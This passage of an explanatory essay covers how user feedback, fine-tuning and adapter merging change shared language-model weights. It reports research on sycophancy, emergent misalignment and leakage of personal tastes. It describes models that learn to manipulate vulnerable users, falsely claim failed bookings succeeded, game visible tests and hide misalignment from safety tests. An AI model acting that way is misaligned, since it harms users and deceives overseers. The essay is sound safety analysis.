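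OpenAI dealt with this by adding an instruction to Codex's prompt. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.

The case is the best public evidence that a reward meant for some users can change a deployed assistant for the rest, but it doesn't show that one person's tuning can do the same. OpenAI wrote the Nerdy option, many people chose it, and the reward came from OpenAI's own scoring rather than those users' ratings. The only account of the case is also OpenAI's, and it omits the underlying rates. The rise without the Nerdy prompt fits a change in shared weights very well, but OpenAI doesn't describe a run with only the Nerdy reward removed,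 which would have shown whether that reward caused the rise.

The spread of "goblin" was easy to notice because the word is rare and funny. If the Nerdy reward had favoured a slightly more confident tone, the same process would have spread that tone, but users would have been less likely to notice it and share examples.

### Prompts that contain a habit

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why some habits that a model learns under one system prompt (text the developer places ahead of the conversation) appear only under that prompt, while others spread. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four habits: mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They trained a separate copy of each model for each habit under each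 of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

The narrowness of each habit was measured as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Results for the goblins varied widely with the training prompt. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared under almost all other prompts, while habits learned under some other prompts did not spread.

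They propose that the model has a default persona, which influences its answers even when a prompt asks for a different one. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the default and the habit spreads. To test this, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt, before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit was, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

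To find where the habit was stored, the researchers ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its internal activity at certain positions in the text with the original model's. For narrow habits, replacing the activity at the system prompt removed more of the effect than replacing it at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. The reverse was true for broad habits. The system prompt and the markers correspond roughly to w and b, respectively, in the two-parameter model.

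Earlier training can make a habit learned later spread further. In one test, researchers first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, using ordinary web text that showed none of the habits they would later teach. They then taught the model those habits under the playful prompt.

| Habit taught under the playful prompt | Gap without the first step | Gap after it |
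|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 points | 51.3 points |
| Agreeing with wrong solutions | 26.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Gaming the visible tests | 18.5 points | −0.1 points |

After the first step, the model gamed the tests as often under other prompts as under the one where it had learned to do so. So a developer who measures how well a personality stays contained in one release can't assume it will stay contained equally well in the next, because the training in between may have moved that personality closer to the default.

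Of these habits, mentioning goblins spread the least, whereas in ChatGPT it did spread. Training may be one reason for the difference. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on written examples that always included the word, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger model, with a reward that only tended to favor mentions of creatures. The two results also use different measures. There can be a gap of 62 points even if mentions rose sharply elsewhere in relative terms, provided goblins were almost never mentioned there before.

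A training prompt that explicitly describes a habit can be very effective at keeping the habit from appearing without the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. With no system prompt, the resulting model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish half of the training data, the model answered in French once the prompt was removed.

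One suggested explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising. If the model would speak Spanish anyway after such an instruction, the examples create little pressure to change the weights. In the two-parameter model, this is like p already being close to 1 wherever c = 1, so neither b nor w has to change. This works only if the prompt describes the right thing. In a test with insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the code's hidden flaws stopped the model from becoming broadly malicious, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed to do so.

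This may be what went wrong with Nerdy. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published call for playful language but don't mention creatures, so the prompt didn't make goblins likely and training had to build that habit into the weights. This suggests that a developer who trains on Ruth's ratings should include a note saying that she wants blunt answers. But the language test shows a limit to this approach, because the French half had no label and French became the default for everyone.

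### Learning from what users say next

Like Cursor's programmers, Ruth can also give feedback by replying, for example, "too long". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model directly from such replies, without ratings or a reward model.

After the user replies, the system shows the model the original question again, this time with the reply attached as a hint. It then works out how likely each token of the original answer is with the hint and without it. The training signal for a token is

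log[p(token | question, reply) / p(token | question)]

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model says yes and then repeats the point in a sentence. The user complains that they asked for only a yes or no. If the hint cuts the probability of the first extra word from 50% to 5%, the signal for that word is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. When the reply is about something unrelated, the hint changes little and the signal is close to zero.

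The method adapts quickly. In a summarizing task, the team trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. A judge with the same tastes preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted to the new ones.

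The longest test put a single copy of Qwen3-8B through 1,500 exchanges. The simulated user had three preferences, one after another, for 500 exchanges each: no emojis, no empty praise at the start or end of an answer, and no long lists with heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judged the results on 256 new prompts. The model learned each preference in turn and kept the earlier ones.

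Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as personalization without forgetting, which is accurate for one user, but they did not test the effect on anyone else. The judge always had the preference that the model was learning, so the study can't show whether a person who likes emojis and long lists would have found the trained model worse, though they quite probably would have. Nothing in the model's input identifies the user, and the hint is gone once training is over, so the model has no information linking the preference to one person. The results with flipped tastes also suggest that two users with opposite tastes who shared the model would keep undoing each other's training.

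The method that personalizes a model for one user can also train a model for everyone. The same paper used SDPO to improve models in general by training them on 14,000 real conversations from many users. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its maths, coding and general knowledge scores also rose slightly. The same update rule can therefore teach a model both that an answer was wrong and that Ruth dislikes padding. The paper warns that users could also steer a model towards unsafe behaviour this way, because SDPO can't distinguish a well-meant reply from a hostile one.

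Personalization may not need training at all. In the summarizing task, SDPO did as well as, and sometimes better than, describing the user's tastes in the original model's prompt, but a description in the prompt doesn't change the shared weights.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the two kinds of lesson before training. Their system, SLIFT, breaks each reply into parts and has the model sort them:

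- A *Fix* is something any correct answer would need, such as getting a fact right.
- A *Spec* is an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy.
- A *Null* is anything that gives no reliable guidance, such as a new request for a poem.

Qwen3-8B sorted 19.4% of the parts of feedback from real conversations as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. These figures are rough because the model did the sorting itself, but they suggest that only about a fifth of what users say in reply to an answer is a good reason to change the answers everyone gets.

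SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fixes, which become the model's normal behaviour. A second adapter, trained on the Specs, reads the task and the draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Training the first adapter on both kinds of feedback instead lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 53.2 to 51.1 on a test of learning from feedback, and from 69.7% to 67.6% on following instructions. So mixing the two slightly harms average quality. These averages don't measure how much worse the answers become for people with unusual tastes.

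The second adapter still receives no information about who is asking. It learns which refinements suit which tasks, and all users share it. If most people who ask about bandsaws are joiners who want one-line answers, it may learn to shorten answers about bandsaws, and a beginner who asks how to change a blade would also get a short answer.

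## How user approval becomes the wrong goal

Suppose Ruth asks whether she can take the guard off the bandsaw for one awkward cut, and her wording makes clear that she hopes for a yes. A model that has copied her taste for bluntness tells her no in a few words, while one that has learned to win approval finds a way to say yes.

The model can learn both lessons from the same thumbs button. In the first case, it learns a habit, and other people may get blunter answers as a result. In the second, it learns to adopt whatever habits each person is likely to approve of. This affects people whose tastes are nothing like Ruth's, including people who never rate anything. Calling approval the model's goal means only that its answers shift towards whatever earns approval, not that the model wants it.

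### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

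The fault was sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

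A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer at 1 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If it has two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The thumbs reward can decide the outcome with less than half the weight because the gap between its two scores is larger than the gap between the primary reward's scores.

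OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe a training run with only the thumbs reward removed. It found that a user's memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Memory could plausibly make it worse, since a model can use a note about somebody's hopes and grievances to infer what that person would like to hear. But memory is stored separately for each user, and restoring the earlier model removed the problem for everyone at once, which suggests that most of the problem was in the shared weights.

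OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the positive test results. The A/B test was probably the least useful check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and a model trained to get users' approval should do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI has since changed its release review.

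### Singling out 2% of users

Six months before this episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when a developer trains on user approval again and again. They used simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approves of encouragement.
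- In travel booking, the booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this and dislikes hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the user's question gives away an opinion.

In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and a second language model rated its answers from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used about 128,000 different opening situations across the four settings.

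The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had undergone safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy conversations and telling travellers that failed bookings had gone through. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. In a second version of the therapy experiment, only some of them did. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

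In the voting results, training nearly erased the preference of a 40% minority because the model had no information about who was asking and had to choose one answer for everybody. Here, the model could please both groups by treating them differently, and the majority's ratings didn't counteract what it learned about the minority. The researchers' blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that vulnerable users fared almost equally badly whatever their share of the population. It suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more than the share, as in the poisoning experiments with 250 documents.

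In a real product, the cue could come from memory, such as a note that a user relies heavily on the assistant's advice. The note would stay in that user's stored data, but the learned behavior toward people with such notes would be in the shared weights, so it would also apply to a stranger with similar notes. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that no attacker planted.

### Filters and safety data

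Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, so it looked safer while still being harmful.

Those tests were poor at detecting manipulation anyway. Models that had learned to manipulate everyone often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores, because the test questions didn't include the cues that triggered the manipulation.

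The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that trained the model against the rejected conversations. Most helped somewhat, but none was clearly best.

In the therapy conversations, the judge spotted most of the harmful behavior, yet the model still learned it. Suppose an answer can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps too indulgent, and the judge removes everything above 1. Users still rate answers at 1 above answers at 0, so training pushes the model towards indulgence, and nothing in the remaining data teaches it to stop at 1. Eventually the judge was rejecting nearly all of these conversations. A developer would therefore have to remove harmful examples and also make sure that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of the acceptable answers,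 which is much harder than filtering alone.

In travel booking, the judge failed differently. It caught the model falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, so the model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, which the judge missed. For example, the model raised doubts about the weather in New York.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one prompt, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. The training had never scored written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the answers alone.

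No real person gave any of these ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback isn't typical of real users and that the setup for the advice conversations is unrealistic. But they argue that the results need only a small minority of users to behave this way, and that some people surely do approve of answers that support their biases, or rate an answer before its harm appears. They also cite a study that found similar effects with real raters, though in less serious situations.

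The reply gives good reason to think such users exist, but it can't establish how often a commercial system would learn to exploit them. The simulated users gave consistent ratings, while real users rarely rate anything, and a commercial developer would combine their ratings with other rewards.

### Hearts from real users

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training on real feedback, using the hearts that people can add to answers from Meta AI, the company's assistant. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They compared three versions of the model in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

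| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

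The goodbyes show the difference between copying a preference and winning approval. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, even though nobody had expressed a preference for ending the conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

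The reward model measured user approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. But approval was the wrong thing to maximize. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals, because people don't send hearts to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. OpenAI's primary reward had served much the same purpose until the April update weakened it.

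Anthropic's data offers some evidence that real users reward harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

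In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give such answers lower scores. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may want to defer to an assistant. The finding still answers part of the objection to the 2024 experiments, because real people approved of answers that may have been bad for them. It doesn't show that Claude learned to seek such people out.

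### From bad advice to a bad character

Approval-seeking comes from what the reward measures. The content of training examples might also change a model's character, even when the examples cover only one narrow subject.

The clearest case comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment. In later work, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for a way to make money quickly.

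Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and three newer models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned behaviour.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
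| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after dangerous sports advice.

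*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers an explanation. It compares GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature with the most control over the misalignment responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down removed most of the malice from the misaligned models.

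One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text. When the fine-tuning data contains bad answers about cars, making a villain more prominent is an easy way to reduce the loss because it raises the probability of all those answers at once. But the villain's character also affects the model's answers on other subjects. The default-persona explanation of the goblins is similar, though the persona here is much worse.

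In mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only after 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The villain feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the usual test still showed no misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning.

Wang and colleagues could also reverse the damage with about 120 examples of secure code, after which the misaligned model gave almost no malicious answers. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. Diluting the bad data had the same effect, as did inoculation prompts, the remedy that had kept a Spanish-speaking habit from spreading.

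Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters with any subtlety, as well as shifting it towards a villainous one. They had each model answer a questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. If they are right, harmful training may also make a model worse at keeping one user's style apart from another's, although they did not test this.

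### Harmless tastes

All of these experiments used data that somebody had made harmful on purpose. But Ruth likes short answers and one timber merchant, and most of what an assistant learns about most people is similarly innocent. We can't assume that evidence about bad medical advice applies to her.

In the closest test so far, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas. The tuned model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Training on popular tastes in the same format had a much smaller effect. One possible reason is that models associate odd tastes with contrary or unpleasant people.

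Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge caution about such figures. They repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers. Training on harmless answers with crude, scatological themes gave 4.52%. They treat these rates as a baseline that a study may find after any unusual but benign training. They also rescored the same set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Much of the gap between two studies can therefore come from scoring. The comparison between unpopular and popular tastes is better evidence than the 15.9% on its own.

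Personal facts can have a similar effect. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the original emergent misalignment study, describes an experiment that trained a model on 90 innocuous details matching Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite soup and composer. A safety audit would not have objected to details like these, but after training on them the model began to identify as Hitler. This happened because the model had already learned enough about Hitler to connect the details to him. Ruth's facts don't match any famous villain, so training on them wouldn't bring out such a character.

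Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, including maths solutions, code and answers to general questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps, but they were also becoming incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment remained below 1%, and the villain feature was not very active. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and training it on benign human text raised that rate by up to three times. So harmless data can strengthen misalignment that a model already has, though it may not create it.

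### Warmth and bluntness

Many more users prefer a warmer tone than like unpopular architecture, and training models to be warmer measurably reduces their reliability. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the assistant's messages to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

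The warm models were wrong more often on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it also widened when the user sounded sad. With one exception, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. *Nature* later published the study under a more careful title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

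The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they define as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Errors rose by three points at worst and fell by 13 at best, so the damage came from the style of the training conversations rather than from fine-tuning itself. If Ruth's taste for bluntness leaked into the model everyone uses, people might find it curt, but it would probably be no less accurate.

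Warmth may weaken safety too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warm models gave in more easily to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a refusal. Both findings could be true if warmth weakens refusals mainly when users apply pressure. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to rewrite the training conversations so that the users are disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming them down, which presumably teaches the model to be kind without giving in.

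### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody is trying to change the model's manner. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Dolly and Alpaca, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, using versions with no safety-related questions. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

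The count rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. It also varied by chance. Two runs that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, so a developer who tests a single run may get a misleading result. Earlier studies that Fraser and colleagues review found the same loss of safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in a Llama model trained only on primary-school maths problems.

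To find the cause, the team kept the questions but replaced the human answers with the model's own. Training on these did far less damage, so the loss of safety seems to come mostly from unfamiliar content or formatting, which forces larger changes in the weights.

When Ruth rates an answer, the model wrote the text, so training on it should erode refusals less than training on text written by people. This doesn't help if users reward the wrong thing, since the manipulative models of 2024 also learned from their own answers. A personal adapter that learns from Ruth's emails and notes is closer to the riskier case of training on human text, even if everything in them is harmless.

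## What happens when personal adapters are merged

A provider could train a personal adapter on one customer's history and later merge it with other customers' adapters to improve the model everyone uses. How much of that customer's personalization reached other users would depend on what the adapter contained and how the adapters were merged.

There seems to be no public evidence that a large provider merges consumers' adapters in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic describe memory as stored text, and Cursor adjusts the shared weights directly. But merging is common on public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an adapter or a whole model. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* that many of the top-ranked models on a leaderboard of open models were made by merging. Most of the evidence about merging therefore comes from models built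 for different tasks, and only a little from adapters that belong to different people.

### What an adapter contains

In October 2026, Sui and colleagues asked how much of a personalized adapter is actually personal. They examined separately trained adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four tasks. From one group of users they worked out the 32 directions that best summarized the group's adapters, then checked how well those directions described the adapters of users outside the group. The measure was

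share captured = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where D is the held-out user's update to one of the model's matrices, Q holds the 32 directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, known as the energy. Directions learned from other users captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the energy, depending on the task. Random directions would capture 0.78%, because 32 is 0.78% of the 4,096 available.

The adapters have a lot in common, but not all of it is shared taste. In a control, the researchers shuffled the training examples among made-up users and trained adapters on the mixtures. Directions from these adapters still captured 37.7% to 53.6% of the energy in real users' updates, so any adapter trained on this kind of data would pick up much of the overlap. Grouping the examples by real user raised the captured energy by another 14 to 21 percentage points.

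The captured share can also be personal, because an adapter can move either way along a shared direction. Ruth's might push answers towards bluntness and another user's might push them just as far towards padding, and the measure would count both as captured. Sui and colleagues also ranked eight shared directions by how much each helped with a query. On a news task, the rankings agreed far better between two queries from the same user (a correlation of 0.40) than between queries from different users (0.06), so shared directions can evidently still carry personal information.

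### Whether adapters memorize

An adapter trained on Ruth's emails might hold her general style or particular sentences from them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, looked for signs of memorization in adapters that they updated repeatedly as users' histories grew. They compared the model's output on the adapter's training texts with its output on other texts by the same users. If the adapter had memorized its training texts, the output should have matched those texts more closely than the others.

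The average word overlap with the real text was 0.261 for both groups, and a second score, based on longer matching sequences, was 0.135 for both. Neither group pulled ahead as the updates accumulated. When the system also retrieved old texts and used them while writing, the gap was only 0.003.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only 20 users, one four-billion-parameter model and one task, writing scientific abstracts from their titles. It would also miss the kind of memorization that matters most to Ruth, because an adapter that had memorized one name in one abstract would barely change the average overlap. Kim and Kim scored only the model's most likely output, and the canary experiments showed that a model can store a number that doesn't appear there. Kim and Kim also did not try to extract secrets or test for membership.

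Membership tests work on models with adapters. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) applied fifteen of them and found that they revealed more when the attacker used the original model as a reference. An attacker who has obtained Ruth's adapter can usually do this, because the adapter is useless without the original model and the attacker will usually have both. Of four defences, only two reduced the leak while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, and leaving some layers of the model without an adapter.

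Training can leak data before the adapter is finished. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that an attacker who tampers with the base model can recover private examples from the gradients, the corrections computed at each training step. This would matter if Ruth's phone trained her adapter and sent the gradients to a server.

None of these studies recovers a person's text directly from the weights in a finished adapter file. This is little reassurance, because anyone with the file can load it into the model and ask questions.

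### Merging 100 adapters

Suppose a provider has N adapters for the same base model, and adapter i changes a weight matrix by ΔWᵢ. The simplest merge takes the average:

ΔW = (ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N) / N

Scaled addition, also called task arithmetic, adds the updates and multiplies the total by a chosen coefficient s:

ΔW = s(ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N)

Other methods are designed to resolve conflicts between adapters. TIES-Merging sets the small numbers in each update to zero. At each position in the matrix, it then averages only the positive or only the negative values, whichever have the larger total magnitude. DARE deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. KnOTS expresses the adapters in a common set of directions before merging so that they line up better.

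In an example with 100 adapters, only Ruth's favours her timber merchant, but 60, including hers, favour blunt answers. The example assumes that each trait changes its own part of the matrix and is equally strong in every adapter that contains it.

| Method | Ruth's merchant (1 user) | Bluntness (60 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1% | 60% |
| Scaled addition, s = 0.3 | 30% | 1,800% |
| TIES-Merging, before final scaling | 100% | 100% |

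Averaging almost removes the merchant. Scaled addition leaves him at 30% of his original strength, however many adapters the provider merges, because no other adapter changes his part of the matrix and s doesn't depend on N. In TIES-Merging, only Ruth's adapter has sizeable values in those positions, so they are averaged over her adapter alone and the merchant keeps his full strength. Real adapters overlap much more, so the methods would differ less, but a method designed to preserve each contributor's skills will tend to preserve their peculiarities too.

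Nobody would use s = 0.3 on 100 similar adapters, because bluntness would reach 1,800%, and a change 18 times too strong would probably wreck the model. To bring bluntness back to 100%, the provider would have to lower s to 1/60, which would cut the merchant to 1.7%. The 30% figure is more realistic for a merge of a few adapters with little in common.

These percentages describe the change in the weights, and behaviour doesn't change in exact proportion to them. Suppose the base model names the merchant in 2% of its answers about timber and Ruth's adapter raises this to 50%. If the log-odds rise in proportion to the adapter's strength, a merge at 1% strength gives 2.1%, which no user would notice. At 30% strength the rate is 6.2%, about three times the base model's rate.

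Experiments support the idea that averaging favours what contributors share. In *Fuse to Forget* (2023), six models each relied on a different shortcut, a superficial cue for guessing the answer. Averaging their weights preserved their ability to do the task but tended to remove the shortcuts. A shortcut shared by two models survived with a small drop in accuracy. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) likewise reports that merging largely preserved shared knowledge and could strengthen it, while unshared knowledge faded quickly, even when each model was trained starting from the previous one.

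A merged model can lose a behaviour and still show traces of the training data. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, averaged adapters for subjects such as art, history and music, then used a membership-style test to tell whether a subject was in the merge. The AUC was about 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. It was about the same for three adapters as for two, although each adapter's share of the average fell from a half to a third. The subjects were partly detectable even though the merged models answered only around 1% of the test questions correctly. The study is small, tested for subjects rather than people, and merged at most three adapters, far fewer than a consumer service would have.

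### Averaging the wrong thing

A LoRA file stores the two factors B and A, not their product, so a provider might be tempted to average all the Bs and all the As separately. For two adapters this gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms multiply one user's B by the other's A, a combination that no training run produced. Suppose each factor is a single number. If B₁ = 2 and A₁ = 3, the first update is 6. If B₂ = −2 and A₂ = −3, the second is also 6. The average of the updates is 6, but both factors average to zero, so averaging the factors separately erases an update that both adapters had in common.

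With 100 adapters, each user's own update gets a weight of 1/10,000, and there are 9,900 mixed terms. That would hide Ruth's merchant, but it could also hide the bluntness or create a habit that none of the users had. The two kinds of averaging give the same result only in special cases, such as when all the adapters have the same A.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the full updates and then compressing the result back to a low rank. The compression may add some protection. The average of 100 rank-8 updates can have a rank of up to 800, and compressing it to rank 8 keeps only the strongest directions, which will mostly be the ones that many users share. This would probably remove Ruth's merchant, unless her adapter changed the weights much more than other people's did.

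### Building adapters from other people's

Some designs reuse parts of personal adapters without merging everything into one model. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) proposes one such design, Per-Pcs, which needs fewer resources than training a full adapter for every user.

They sort users into 50 groups with similar histories and pick the most active user in each group who has agreed to share. They train an adapter for each of these sharers and cut it into pieces, one for each layer of the model. Each piece also gets a gate, a short list of numbers that indicates what kind of text the piece is good for. When a new user arrives, the system runs that person's history through the model, compares the model's internal activity at each layer with the gates, and selects the best-matching pieces. The new adapter is a weighted sum of those pieces:

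ΔW = w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_kB_kA_k

The weights add up to 1. The system stores only the weights and a list of the pieces it chose, so it needs 38 times less storage and seven times less computation than a separately trained adapter. In movie tagging, accuracy rose from 34.0% without personalization to 41.0%, compared with 46.3% for an adapter trained on the user's own data. When Sui and colleagues ran the same task, borrowed pieces raised accuracy less, from 47.0% for a model adapted to the task but not the user to 50.3%, compared with 61.9% for a user's own adapter.

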